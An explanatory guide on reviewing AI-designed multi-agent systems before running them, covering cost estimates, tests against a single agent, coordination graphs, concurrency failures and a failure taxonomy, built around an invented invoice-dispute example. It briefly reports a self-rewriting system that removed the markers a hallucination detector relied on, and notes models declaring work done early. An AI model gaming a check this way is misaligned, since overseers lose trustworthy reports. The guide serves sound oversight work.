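# Checking a multi-agent system designed by an AI model before running it

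## What a model-proposed multi-agent system is

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task and pass results to one another. Engineers used to design these systems by hand, choosing the roles, writing the instructions and connecting the parts. Language models can now do this too, and they often also write the program that runs the system. A design made this way is a model-proposed architecture. A person or team, the operator, still decides whether the system may run and is responsible for what it does. Because no colleague designed it, no colleague can explain to the operator why, for example, it has four agents rather than one, or why one of them can send email.

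### Agents, tools and orchestrators

An agent is a language model working in a loop. The model receives a written instruction, called a prompt, and replies by requesting an action. A surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before requesting the next action. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The actions it can request are its tools, such as a web search, a database query, an email account, or the shell, the command line through which a program can do almost anything on a computer. Tools let a model do more than produce text, so its mistakes can affect files, accounts and other people. People use the word "agent" in different ways. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use it seem to assume everyone else shares their definition, and a proposal may apply it to anything from a single model call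 to a program that works unattended for hours.

The orchestrator starts the agents and carries results from one to the next. It may be an ordinary script or an agent itself. It follows a coordination plan, a set of rules for which agent does what, which agent receives each message, how several results are combined, and when work stops. Each agent may also have a contract that states the form of its input and output, such as "a list of file names and nothing else". Fan-out means starting many agents at once, usually one for each item in a list. It makes these systems grow large easily, because the same line of code that starts ten agents for a list of ten will start 600 for a list of 600.

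Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists three failures that become more likely the longer the company's model, Claude, works on a complex task in one context window (the text a model can take into account at once). Claude may stop early and declare the job done, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to prefer its own findings when it has to check them. It also loses details of the original instruction, including prohibitions, as it repeatedly summarises a long conversation. Anthropic's remedy is to divide the work among separate agents with narrow goals and fresh context windows, though only measurement can show whether they do better than one agent on a given task.

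### Description, configuration and code

A proposal can reach the operator as a description or diagram, a configuration, or executable code, and often as more than one of these.

A reviewer learns the system's purpose, its roles and roughly the order of work from a description. Reading it is the quickest way to find out that the model has misunderstood the task. The description usually leaves out the prompts, the agents' access and what happens when an agent fails. Diagrams can be stricter. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) describes MermaidFlow, a system that writes its designs in a formal diagram notation so that a program can check them for validity before anything runs.

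A configuration is a structured file that lists each agent's role, tools, connections and contract, and often its prompt and model. A reviewer can check it line by line. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) includes detailed traces of a system that turns a task description into a team of agents. In one trace, the request was for a system that solves competition mathematics problems by pure reasoning, with no tool use. The resulting specification gave a web-search tool to the agent that classifies the problems and to the agent that checks the solutions. A reviewer can find this conflict in a minute by comparing the request with the tool lists, but not by reading the design's prose summary, which has nothing about tools.

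But a configuration only specifies what the code should do. In another trace from Xu and Tai, the specification for one agent listed a web-search tool and an output with named fields. The Python module that the system then generated never used the tool, and passed on the model's raw text without extracting the fields. An automatic checker caught both faults on its first pass, but a reviewer who saw only the configuration could not have caught them.

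Code determines what the orchestrator will do, even in cases nobody thought to describe. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can write such code, and the manual for that feature, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, includes a short script that audits a website's code for missing login checks. One agent lists the files, a separate agent audits each file, and the last line discards empty results. An agent that fails permanently returns an empty result, so a file whose audit failed is missing from the final list. The script's one-line description, "Audit every route handler", leaves this out. Code also takes work to review because, as Yue and colleagues point out, its structure is implicit in the control flow, so a reviewer has to reconstruct who passes what to whom.

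### How models produce designs

A meta-agent is a model or agent that designs other agents. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, gave the field its name and one of its first general methods, which works as a loop:

1. The researchers may seed an archive with known designs, such as asking a model to reason step by step.
2. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new system in words, and writes it as one Python function inside a framework of fewer than 100 lines. It reviews its own draft twice for novelty.
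3. The new system attempts practice questions with known answers, and its success rate becomes its score. If the code produces errors, the meta-agent revises it, up to five times.
4. The design and its score enter the archive, and the loop starts again.

Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds of design on visual logic puzzles and 30 on each of four question sets, covering reading, mathematics, science and general questions. GPT-4 designed the systems, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 did the work inside them. Later designs built on earlier ones. On the puzzles, later designs kept reusing a pattern from round 3 (produce several answers, refine them, combine the best), and the best design's feedback scheme drew on ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12.

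The score in these experiments measured only task performance, so the search did not favour cheap or cautious designs. The tasks were questions with a single answer, so a bad design could do little harm beyond answering wrongly. Hu and colleagues still ran all generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand, reasoning that a model's limitations can make its code destructive even without malicious intent. A good score can also mislead. Madžar and Mekterović (2026) give an example in their survey, also titled *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. When researchers told the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, to reduce its hallucinations about tool use, it removed the markers that the hallucination detector relied on.

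Madžar and Mekterović sort 33 methods by how much the designing model may change. At the lowest level, it can rewrite only a single prompt. At successive levels, it can change the prompts and examples throughout a fixed pipeline, the connections between agents, interchangeable modules such as planning and memory, and finally the entire program. *GRAFT* (November 2026) gives examples across the same range: DSPy tunes prompts and examples, GPTSwarm tunes prompts and connections, and the method of Hu and colleagues searches over whole programs. It helps an operator to know this early, because whatever the model could not change is still as people wrote it. Opinions differ on how much a reviewer gains when the model may write the whole program. Hu and colleagues count readability among the advantages of code, while Madžar and Mekterović call it only "nominally readable" because opaque control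 flow builds up over successive revisions.

The survey also reports that in 2026 researchers increasingly train a generator once and then use it to produce designs with little compute, because searching afresh for each input takes a lot. Other systems, including Xu and Tai's, skip the search and produce one design per task by reasoning. For a request to complete Python functions, Xu and Tai's system spent 122 seconds analysing the request, 198 on a plan with four agents and six connections, and 474 on looking up outside information, about 13 minutes in all, before it wrote a Python module for each agent. Xu and Tai call the result verified. Before the run, this means that the code loads correctly and that a model has simulated each agent on sample inputs and found the outputs acceptable, which is weaker evidence than a trial. A design made for one task also has no track record when the operator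 receives it.

Some meta-agents involve the user earlier. The one in *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) turns a plain-language request into a form with questions about scope, safety constraints, tools and tests. Once the user confirms the form, the meta-agent writes the configuration and prompts. It then tests the new agent and patches its prompts, settings or tools until the agent meets the target scores, so the final agent may differ from the version first built from the form.

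### Dynamic workflows in Claude Code

Claude Code gained model-written orchestration in late May 2026, under the name dynamic workflows. The main example in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* is Jarred Sumner's translation of Bun, a large software project, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He produced roughly 750,000 lines of Rust in eleven days, with 99.8% of the existing tests passing. In one of his workflows, hundreds of agents wrote files in parallel, with two reviewers on each file. Anthropic also suggests using the feature for office work, such as ranking 80 résumés or searching six months of incident messages for recurring causes. Sumner could check his result against the existing tests, but a résumé ranking has no test suite to check it against.

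The user describes a task and Claude writes a JavaScript script for it. A separate program, the runtime, executes the script in the background. The script mainly uses three functions. `agent()` starts one agent with a prompt, `pipeline()` starts one for each item in a list, and `parallel()` runs a set of agents at the same time and waits for all of them. The script can require an agent to answer in a fixed data format, and the call fails if the agent has not done so after five attempts. Intermediate results stay in the script's variables, and only the final answer returns to the conversation with Claude.

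The script itself cannot open a file, run a shell command or load a software library. The agents it directs read and write files and run commands, so even a ten-line script that looks harmless can direct agents that can delete files. A reviewer who understands the script knows how the agents will work together but not what they can access or change, because rules outside the script set their permissions.

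Anthropic's runtime saves each run's script to a file. The user can read the script, compare it with an earlier run's, or edit and relaunch it. Where the product prompts for approval, the user can also read the script before the first agent starts.

### A plan in a script and a plan in an agent's head

Claude Code also offers agent teams, in which a lead agent hands out work turn by turn. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* distinguishes traditional workflows, which follow predefined code paths, from agents, which keep control of their own decisions and adapt to what they find. A reviewer can read all of a script's loops and branches before it runs. With a lead agent, the reviewer can read the prompt, but most of the plan does not exist yet because each assignment depends on what came back from the one before.

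A reviewer who has read them still does not know what a run will do. Yue and colleagues separate the template (the reusable design), the realized graph (the structure one run uses) and the trace (the step-by-step record of what happened). In the login-check audit, the template has one line for the fan-out, but the number of agents depends on the list of files that the first agent returns. What each auditor does inside its own loop appears only in the trace.

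Fixed plans break when a tool changes or an unforeseen case turns up. *MAS²* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this its main objection to systems that a model generates once and then runs unchanged. In its alternative, one agent drafts the design, a second assigns a language model to each role, and a third, the rectifier, monitors the run. The rectifier steps in when something fails outright or when spending passes a set budget. It may swap a tool, reword a prompt or revise the workflow's code, and the run continues from where it stood. An operator who approved the original design has not seen the revised one. Overspending also triggers a rewrite in this system, whereas most operators would expect the run to stop.

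### An invented example: 600 disputed invoices

The following system is invented. A company has 600 invoices in dispute with its suppliers and asks a model to design a system that settles them. In outline, the model proposes this:

```
repeat
    planner: list the open disputes and plan the work
    for each open dispute, at the same time:
        one reader: read the invoice and the supplier's
                    messages, propose a settlement
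        three checkers: check the reader's proposal
    one writer: update the ledger and email the suppliers
until no dispute is open
```

The design combines three patterns that Anthropic lists as common: a fan-out whose results one agent merges, checkers that try to find fault with another agent's work, and a loop that runs until a condition is met.

Suppose that each agent call, meaning one agent's whole piece of work from prompt to final answer, uses 40,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill, and that a million tokens cost $3. The first round then comes to:

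| Role | Agent calls | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 40,000 | $0.12 |
| Readers | 600 | 24,000,000 | $72.00 |
| Checkers | 1,800 | 72,000,000 | $216.00 |
| Writer | 1 | 40,000 | $0.12 |
| Total | 2,402 | 96,080,000 | $288.24 |

The flat figure is crude, and probably too low for a writer with up to 600 settlements to record, but it is good enough to show that the checkers account for three quarters of the cost. The 2,402 calls also exceed the 1,000 agents that Claude Code's runtime allows in one run, so the company would have to split the work or use another runtime.

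The design doesn't limit the number of rounds, so a supplier who rejects every offer keeps a dispute open indefinitely. A second full round would bring the bill to $576.48. The costliest mistakes would come from the writer, even though it accounts for only 12 cents of the first round, because it is the only agent whose job is to change the ledger or contact a supplier.

### The operator's questions

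Before the system settles a single invoice, and for as long as it runs, its operator needs answers to these questions, in this order:

1. Would one agent, or an ordinary program with a few model calls, settle the disputes as well for less?
2. Does the coordination plan hold together? What happens, for example, when the three checkers disagree, or when a dispute never closes?
3. Do the code and the prompts match the plan, and what else do they do?
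4. What can each agent read, change or send, and does its own step require that?
5. What stops the system from outside if it works too fast, spends too much or strays beyond the 600 invoices?
6. How does it behave in a trial in which no ledger entry and no email is real?
7. Who approves the run, exactly which version do they approve, and which later changes need a new decision?
8. If a run goes wrong, who notices, how do they stop it, and what can they still undo?
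9. After all these checks, what does the operator still not know?

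## Is the proposed system better than a single agent?

In comparisons, multi-agent systems have performed anywhere from much better to much worse than single agents, depending on the task and the model. The operator therefore needs to test the proposed system on the actual work, against the simplest system that could do it. For the 600 invoices, the simplest system is an ordinary script that starts one agent per invoice. The script already splits the job into 600 pieces, so the test only has to show what the planner, the checkers and the separate writer add.

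### Setting up the test

1. Collect cases with known answers and keep them from the designing model. The company could use old disputes that its staff have already settled.
2. Give the single agent the same model, tools and documents as the proposal, and write its prompt with equal care.
3. Run both systems on every case with the same token budget. Then run the single agent again at the lower budget it would normally use.
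4. Repeat each run at least three times. Record accuracy, cost, time and the variation between runs.
5. List the cases that only one of the systems got right.

The cases must be new to the designing model because a search that keeps the best of many designs also favours designs that scored well by luck. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) repeated the design loop of Hu and colleagues, with GPT-4o producing 30 designs per run and GPT-3.5 answering the questions. On a set of general exam questions, the winning designs from one search method averaged 76.6% on the practice questions and 65.8% on new ones.

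Unless the proposed system and the single agent have equal computing budgets, the test may only show that more computing helps. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one navigation puzzle GPT-5.4 alone scored 10.0%, while workflows built from its smaller versions averaged 89.1%. But the workflows could make up to 20 model calls per puzzle, and GPT-5.4 made one. A simple way to give a single agent more computing is to run it several times and take the most common answer. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues, 2026), this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on school mathematics from 87.1% to 92.6% but lowered it on harder mathematics from 50.9% to 37.7%. The operator may therefore have to try more than one way of using the single agent's extra tokens.

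The score from a single run can be misleading. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, ran a debate system called ChatEval three times on the same 400 exam questions, and its score ranged from 67% to 74%. Scores from small test sets are even less certain. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used only 20 tasks from each of two benchmarks and estimated the uncertainty of each score at about 20 percentage points either way.

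The list of disagreements helps show whether a difference in scores is luck. Suppose the company tests both systems on 200 old disputes, and the single agent gets 180 right and the proposed system 188. If the proposed system fixed eight of the single agent's errors and introduced none, that is good evidence that it is better. If it fixed 20 and introduced 12, the difference could easily be luck.

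The system's running time depends on how many calls have to wait for an earlier one. The three checkers can run at the same time, but only after the reader has finished, so each invoice takes two calls in a row, or 80,000 tokens. A single agent that needs 60,000 tokens would probably finish sooner.

### Six systems against one agent

Fu and colleagues gave six multi-agent systems and a single agent the same model (GPT-4.1), tools and scoring rules. Each system answered 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks three times. The last two columns show how many percentage points each system scored above or below the single agent on its best and worst benchmarks.

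| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Best benchmark | Worst benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,713 | | |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,037 | +16 (mixed reasoning) | −12 (competition mathematics) |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,023 | +22 (following instructions) | −44 (competition mathematics) |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 32,987 | +10 (programming) | −21 (competition mathematics) |
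| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,654 | +7 (programming) | −25 (mixed reasoning) |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,725 | +6 (programming) | −26 (exam questions) |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,635 | +5 (programming) | −31 (competition mathematics) |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent overall, and it did so in all three runs. It is also the closest of the six to a model-proposed architecture, because it evolves its agents' prompts. But about 65 of its roughly 100 extra correct answers per run came from the mixed-reasoning benchmark. The competition-mathematics set has only 30 questions, so the drops there are the least certain.

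The systems had the same limits on steps but not on tokens. The three weakest used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, which may explain part of their low scores. A shortage of tokens does not explain ChatEval's result, because it used more than four times as many as the single agent. In one ChatEval run on school mathematics, Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final one for 371 questions. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers and changed 36 right answers to wrong ones.

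The ranking changed on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that require web searches and reading files. Jarvis solved 46.7% of them with fewer tokens than the single agent, which solved 37.6%. EvoAgent solved slightly fewer than the single agent and used more than three times as many tokens. When the researchers switched to another model, Qwen3-32B, all six systems did worse than the single agent. They ran each system only once on these tasks. Even so, an operator who changes the model after testing should repeat the test.

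Fu and colleagues also tried a workflow in which Claude Code created agents during the run, again with GPT-4.1 as the model. It solved 66.7% of the GAIA tasks using about 53,000 tokens per task, far fewer than any of the others. This is the study's most encouraging result for model-written orchestration, but the workflow ran on different software with different limits, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from dividing the work.

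### How the structure changes the result

Kim and colleagues compared structures rather than named products. The latest version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and matched computing budgets. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarises an earlier version with 180 combinations, so its figures are out of date. In an independent system, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised system, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks it. In a decentralised system, the agents discuss the work among themselves. A hybrid system has both an orchestrator and discussion among the agents.

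| Structure | Average success | Turns per task | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

On average, three of the four structures roughly matched the single agent but took about four to six times as many turns. The last column estimates, from the records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents.

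The averages cover tasks with very different results. On questions for financial analysts, the centralised structure raised accuracy from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every multi-agent structure did worse than a single agent. Independent agents scored 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent, a relative loss of 70.0%. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. The token budget was fixed, so messages between the agents used tokens they needed for the task.

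Kim and colleagues used a statistical model of their results to derive a rule of thumb that extra agents add little or do harm once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of AI model and benchmark in their software and command-line tests. However, the term that expresses it in the statistical model is no longer statistically significant once the calculation allows for there being only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). One exception to the rule is a set of office tasks on which a single agent scored 62.9% and a decentralised team scored 66.4%. Because a single agent scores 90% on the invoices, the rule gives good reason to doubt the proposed system, but not to reject it without testing.

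The statistical model can't replace a test either. It correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations that the researchers held back, but these came from the same benchmarks as the data used to fit it. For three newer models on a web-research benchmark, it predicted every time that the hybrid would be best, and it never was. Coordination still helped these newer models on that benchmark. The best multi-agent structure beat the single agent by only 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by 14 with both Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

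### Tasks that reward division of labour

Most benchmarks may be poorly suited to showing the benefits of coordination. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, point out that researchers usually test multi-agent systems on single mathematics questions, short functions and short factual questions. One agent can already handle these, so a team has little to add. Most of the ten benchmarks that Fu and colleagues used are of this kind.

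Guo and colleagues made harder tasks out of 12 existing datasets, covering documents, slides, charts, code, mathematics and finance, among others. Each new task bundles several questions. They then compared workflows with single agents that had the same computing budget. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, a single agent with tools and skills scored 30.8% and a workflow scored 47.5%. Training the workflow's designer raised the workflow's score to 51.4%. With an even smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, switching from a single agent to a workflow raised the score from 20.7% to 32.1% without any training.

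Because the budgets were equal, this is good evidence that division of labour alone can help. However, the tests used small models, and a bundle of questions is easy to divide. The single-agent scores in these tests and in the finance test were all below 45%, so the results do not contradict the rule of thumb.

The full set of 600 invoices is also a bundle, but the script has already divided it, so the remaining question is whether a single dispute can be divided further. A dispute over one wrong price probably can't be, but one that involves a long contract, delivery records and months of emails might be. The operator could send only disputes of the second kind to several agents, and can use the old disputes in the test set to find out which ones can be divided.

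### Trying a simpler version of the proposal

A third option is to trim the proposed system, because models often propose more parts than the task needs. In *MetaAgent*, Zhang, Liu and Xiao (2025) had a model design agents, the stages of the work and the conditions for moving between stages. The first drafts often failed because they had too many stages, so a second pass compared the stages in pairs and merged those whose agents had similar roles. After these merges, the generated systems could compete with hand-made ones. They reached 97% of the average score of the best hand-made system on machine-learning tasks, and passed 50% more checkpoints than a hand-made system in a software-development test.

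The obvious agents to remove from the invoice system are two of its three checkers, which would lower the cost per invoice from $0.48 to $0.24. The operator can run the smaller system on the same test cases to see how many correct results those two checkers were adding.

A second option is to keep the plan but have a single agent carry it out. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues tested this on workflows optimised by an automatic search, with one agent following each role's prompt in turn in a single conversation. The agent roughly matched the original teams. With workflows from AFlow, an established search method, it scored 91.1% against the teams' 90.1% on one programming benchmark, 53.8% against 55.6% on hard mathematics, and 68.4% against 72.1% on questions that combine several documents. Plain prompting did clearly worse on some benchmarks, such as reading comprehension, where it scored 66.2%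 and the single agent following the workflow scored 81.1%. In these tests, most of the benefit came from breaking the task into steps, and giving each step its own agent added little.

The single agent costs less because one conversation can reuse what the model has already computed, while separate agents each have to process the shared text again. For the multi-document questions, the estimated cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53. The researchers calculated this saving by assuming ideal reuse and did not measure it. When they ran an open model themselves, time per task barely changed (53.5 seconds against 55.0).

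The method uses a single conversation, so it cannot mix different models. In a pilot study, though, a workflow that mixed two models mostly did no better than the best workflow that used only one of them. The method may also work poorly for the invoices, because the checkers would see all of the reader's reasoning. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to prefer its own findings when it checks them, so a checker with a fresh context may catch more errors.

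Cadet and colleagues offer some guidance on what to change if the proposal does need several agents. They collected 28,568 workflows that GPT-5.4 had designed for 26 logic puzzles, including the failures that a search normally throws away. They looked for features that went with higher scores, then checked them on searches they had set aside. Three patterns held up:

- Workflows scored about 4.5 points lower if they began with several agents solving the same puzzle separately and one agent merging their answers.
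- They scored about 13.5 points higher if agents took turns adding to a shared document.
- They scored about 11.8 points higher if their prompts were longer than the median. Longer prompts tended to be more specific.

These are median differences across puzzles, and many individual puzzles showed no clear effect. They are also correlations among one model's designs for puzzles without tools. Padding a prompt will not help, and a shared document uses more tokens as it grows. The first pattern is not a reason to avoid starting one reader per invoice, since those readers work on different problems. It would apply if the model proposed three readers for every invoice and a fourth agent to merge their answers.

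### When does the design pay for itself?

A generated system has a cost before it answers anything: the designing model's tokens, the trial runs during the search and the hours that staff spend reviewing the result. El and colleagues worked out how many questions a designed system must answer before this cost pays off. If the design costs D, each question costs c and the system answers a share a of them correctly, then after n questions:

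```
cost per correct answer = (D + n × c) / (n × a)
```

As n grows, the design cost contributes less to the result, which approaches c / a. The system can therefore break even only if its c / a is lower than that of the hand-made alternative.

El and colleagues compared AI-designed systems with the best of seven hand-made ones on four question sets. On reading comprehension and general exam questions, one search method broke even after about 15,000 questions. On multilingual mathematics and graduate-level science, no search method ever broke even, even though accuracy in mathematics rose from 38.4% to between 41.2% and 53.5%, depending on the method. The models in this study are old, so the figure of 15,000 will not carry over to current models, but the formula for the break-even point still applies.

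For one round of the invoices, the comparison looks like this, leaving out the 24 cents for the planner and the writer:

| | Single agent | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per invoice | 60,000 | 160,000 |
| Cost per invoice | $0.18 | $0.48 |
| Cost for 600 invoices | $108 | $288 |
| Design cost | $0 | $500 |
| Correct settlements | 540 (90%) | 564 (94%) |

By the formula, the proposal never breaks even. Its c / a is $0.51, compared with $0.20 for the single agent. But this measure counts only the few cents wasted on a wrong answer, which makes sense only if someone can recognise the error and try again. El and colleagues say the measure best suits tasks with reliable checks. A wrong settlement may cost the company far more than the tokens.

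The cost of each additional correct settlement is a more useful measure here. The proposal costs $680 more in total ($500 for the design and $180 for running it) and gets 24 more invoices right, which is about $28 per additional correct settlement. The operator should compare this with the cost of a wrong settlement, including overpayments, staff time and trouble with the supplier. The proposal is well worth the money if a wrong settlement costs $200, but the company should accept the errors if it costs $10. The amounts involved also matter because 24 is a net figure. A system that fixes 30 small errors but makes six large new ones could leave the company worse off.

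The $28 should also be less than what the same results would cost another way. Suppose that staff could find 24 of the single agent's 60 errors by reviewing the 100 invoices it was least sure about, at $5 each. That would cost $500, or about $21 per corrected invoice. The single agent might also improve if it had the proposal's budget of 160,000 tokens, which is enough to settle each invoice twice and, in most cases, a third time if the two results differ. If that raised its share of correct settlements to 93%, running costs would be about equal, and the $500 spent on designing the proposal would buy only six more correct settlements, at $83 each.

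The $500 is spent only once, so the cost of each additional correct settlement falls as the system handles more invoices. It approaches $7.50 but never drops below it, because the system also costs an extra $0.30 per invoice. If avoiding an error is worth $20, the proposed system pays for itself after 1,000 invoices, provided that later disputes resemble the ones in the test. If avoiding an error is worth less than $7.50, the system never pays for itself.

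These figures leave out one possible reason for separate agents. The reader agent handles messages from suppliers, and the company may not want one agent to control both the ledger and the email account. The company could get that separation with just two agents, or with one agent and an ordinary program that makes the ledger entries.

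## Checking the coordination plan

If the proposed system still looks worthwhile after that test, the operator can redraw its coordination plan as a graph to check it before paying for a run. Each agent, record and outside party becomes a point, and each message becomes an arrow from sender to receiver. The graph exposes missing steps that are easy to overlook in prose, because a missing step leaves an arrow with nothing at one end.

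### Redrawing the proposal as a graph

For the invoice system, the arrows fit in a table. The last column lists questions that the model's outline leaves open.

| From | To | Message | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Planner | Open disputes | Is a dispute open while a supplier considers an offer? |
| Planner | 600 readers | One dispute each | What does the planner add to a plain list? |
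| Invoice files, supplier emails | Readers | Documents | What does a reader do if a document is missing? |
| Readers | 1,800 checkers | Proposed settlements | Do the checkers see the documents too? |
| Checkers | Writer | Three verdicts per invoice | What happens when they disagree? |
| Readers | Writer | Settlements to carry out | Is this the version that the checkers saw? |
| Writer | Ledger, suppliers | Entries and emails | What if the entry succeeds and the email fails? |
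| Ledger | Planner | Disputes still open | How many rounds may there be? |

Every input in the plan needs a source. The outline gives the checkers only the proposal, and without the invoice to compare it with, they can catch little more than proposals that contradict themselves. An agent that lacks a document may also wrongly report that nobody has it. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Some final reports described files as "not provided" when another agent had them and nobody had asked it for them.

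Every message needs a contract that a program can test. For a reader's output, it could look like this:

```
invoice_id   one of the 600 on the list
status       "proposal", "cannot decide" or "failed"
amount       from 0 to the invoiced amount
evidence     the documents the reader relied on
version      the state of the ledger record when the reader saw it
```

A reader can use the status "cannot decide" instead of guessing. If the contracts are written in a fixed form, a program can also compare the two ends of each arrow. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proposes a notation for this that rules out certain mismatched connections before the system runs.

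Every loop needs a limit, and the invoice system's loop has none. Its next round would also start as soon as the writer finishes, although suppliers may take days to answer. Almost all 600 disputes would still be open, so the writer would email the suppliers again. The plan therefore needs a status such as "waiting for supplier" that keeps a dispute out of the next round. It also needs a limit of perhaps three rounds, after which the remaining disputes go to a member of staff. At $288.24 per full round, three rounds would cost $864.72.

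Every agent also needs a stopping condition. A reader could stop when it returns any of the three statuses, and the orchestrator could stop after 20 tool calls. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw whole teams of agents that kept questioning each other and never submitted a result.

The operator can then follow one invoice through the graph, first with everything working and then with a failure at each arrow in turn. Depending on their permissions, agents may also influence each other through channels not shown in the graph, such as shared files.

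### Deadlocks, overwritten records, repeated actions and lost results

In a deadlock, agents wait for each other and none can continue. The operator should look on the graph for a circle of agents in which each needs something from the next before it can act. The classic example is Edsger Dijkstra's puzzle in which five philosophers share five forks, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, they wait forever. *DPBench* (2026) tests language models on this puzzle. When five agents acted at the same time without communicating, they deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and in 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they acted one at a time, four of the six agents tested never deadlocked.

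Within a round of the invoice system, the arrows run only one way, so this kind of deadlock can't occur. But the system can still hang if the writer waits for all 600 readers, because one reader that never finishes holds up the other 599 settlements. A time limit for each reader solves this, as long as the plan covers what happens to an invoice whose reader runs out of time.

Two agents can also overwrite each other's work. If both read the same version of a record and then change it, the second to save erases the first one's change. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control*, point out that language models make this more likely because they may take minutes between reading and writing. They cite a coding system called CAID, which scored 63.3% when each agent had its own copy of the files but 55.5% when the agents shared one, which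 was worse than the 57.2% a single agent scored. The operator shouldn't assume that the underlying software prevents such conflicts. According to *S-Bus* (2026), the popular frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen have no rules about which agent owns which text.

*CoAgent* (2026) lists three ways current systems avoid conflicts: they run one agent at a time, give each agent its own records to change, or let each agent work on a copy and merge the copies at the end. The invoice system has only one writer, which helps, but its readers can still conflict. Suppose a supplier has issued one credit note for $500 and has two invoices in dispute. Two readers may each find the credit unused and deduct it, so the company claims it twice. Giving all of a supplier's invoices to the same reader would prevent this.

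Staff use the ledger too. If they record a payment after a reader has looked at the invoice, the reader's proposal is out of date. The program that makes the ledger entries can compare the record's current version with the one in the reader's contract, and send the invoice back if they differ. Locking the record would also be safe, but nobody else could use it while the agents work.

Retries can repeat an action that has already worked. If the writer sends an email and the confirmation gets lost, the writer gets an error and sends the email again. Only an idempotent action is safe to repeat, because it has the same effect whether it happens once or several times. Setting an invoice's balance to $400 is idempotent, but subtracting $100 from it is not.

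For other actions, the usual protection is an idempotency key, a label sent with each request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key computed from the agent, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. That would not work if the writer reworded its email before retrying, because new content produces a new key. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) recommends that the surrounding program keep one key for each intended action. Here, the invoice number and offer number would be enough to form that key.

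If a service does not accept keys, the program has to check whether the first attempt worked before it repeats the action. In the experiments in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, a status check that missed delayed or unfinished actions led to worse results than no check, because agents trusted it when they should have asked for help. If the outcome stays unknown, the safest course is to leave the decision to a person.

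Results can also disappear when an agent fails, as in the login-check script that discarded empty answers. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that runs with wrong results often finish without any clear error. The script should therefore count every outcome. If 600 invoices go in, the numbers settled, waiting, referred to staff and failed must add up to 600. The script should also count missing verdicts, because under the rule "settle unless a checker objects", three crashed checkers count as approval. Checking that the script keeps these counts requires reading its code.

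### A checklist of 14 failure modes

The graph shows gaps in the plan, but agents can also fail to follow a complete plan. For these failures, the operator can use the taxonomy in the October 2025 version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025). Six experts read 150 traces from five multi-agent systems, each spending more than 20 hours. They described what went wrong without a fixed list of failures, and grouped the descriptions until new traces added nothing. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces separately, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

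OpenAI's o1 model then applied the definitions to 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its agreement with the human experts was lower, at 0.77. The percentages below add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures found, not of the runs affected.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | An agent ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
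| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent does another agent's job | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent repeats finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent reverts to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Unawareness of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
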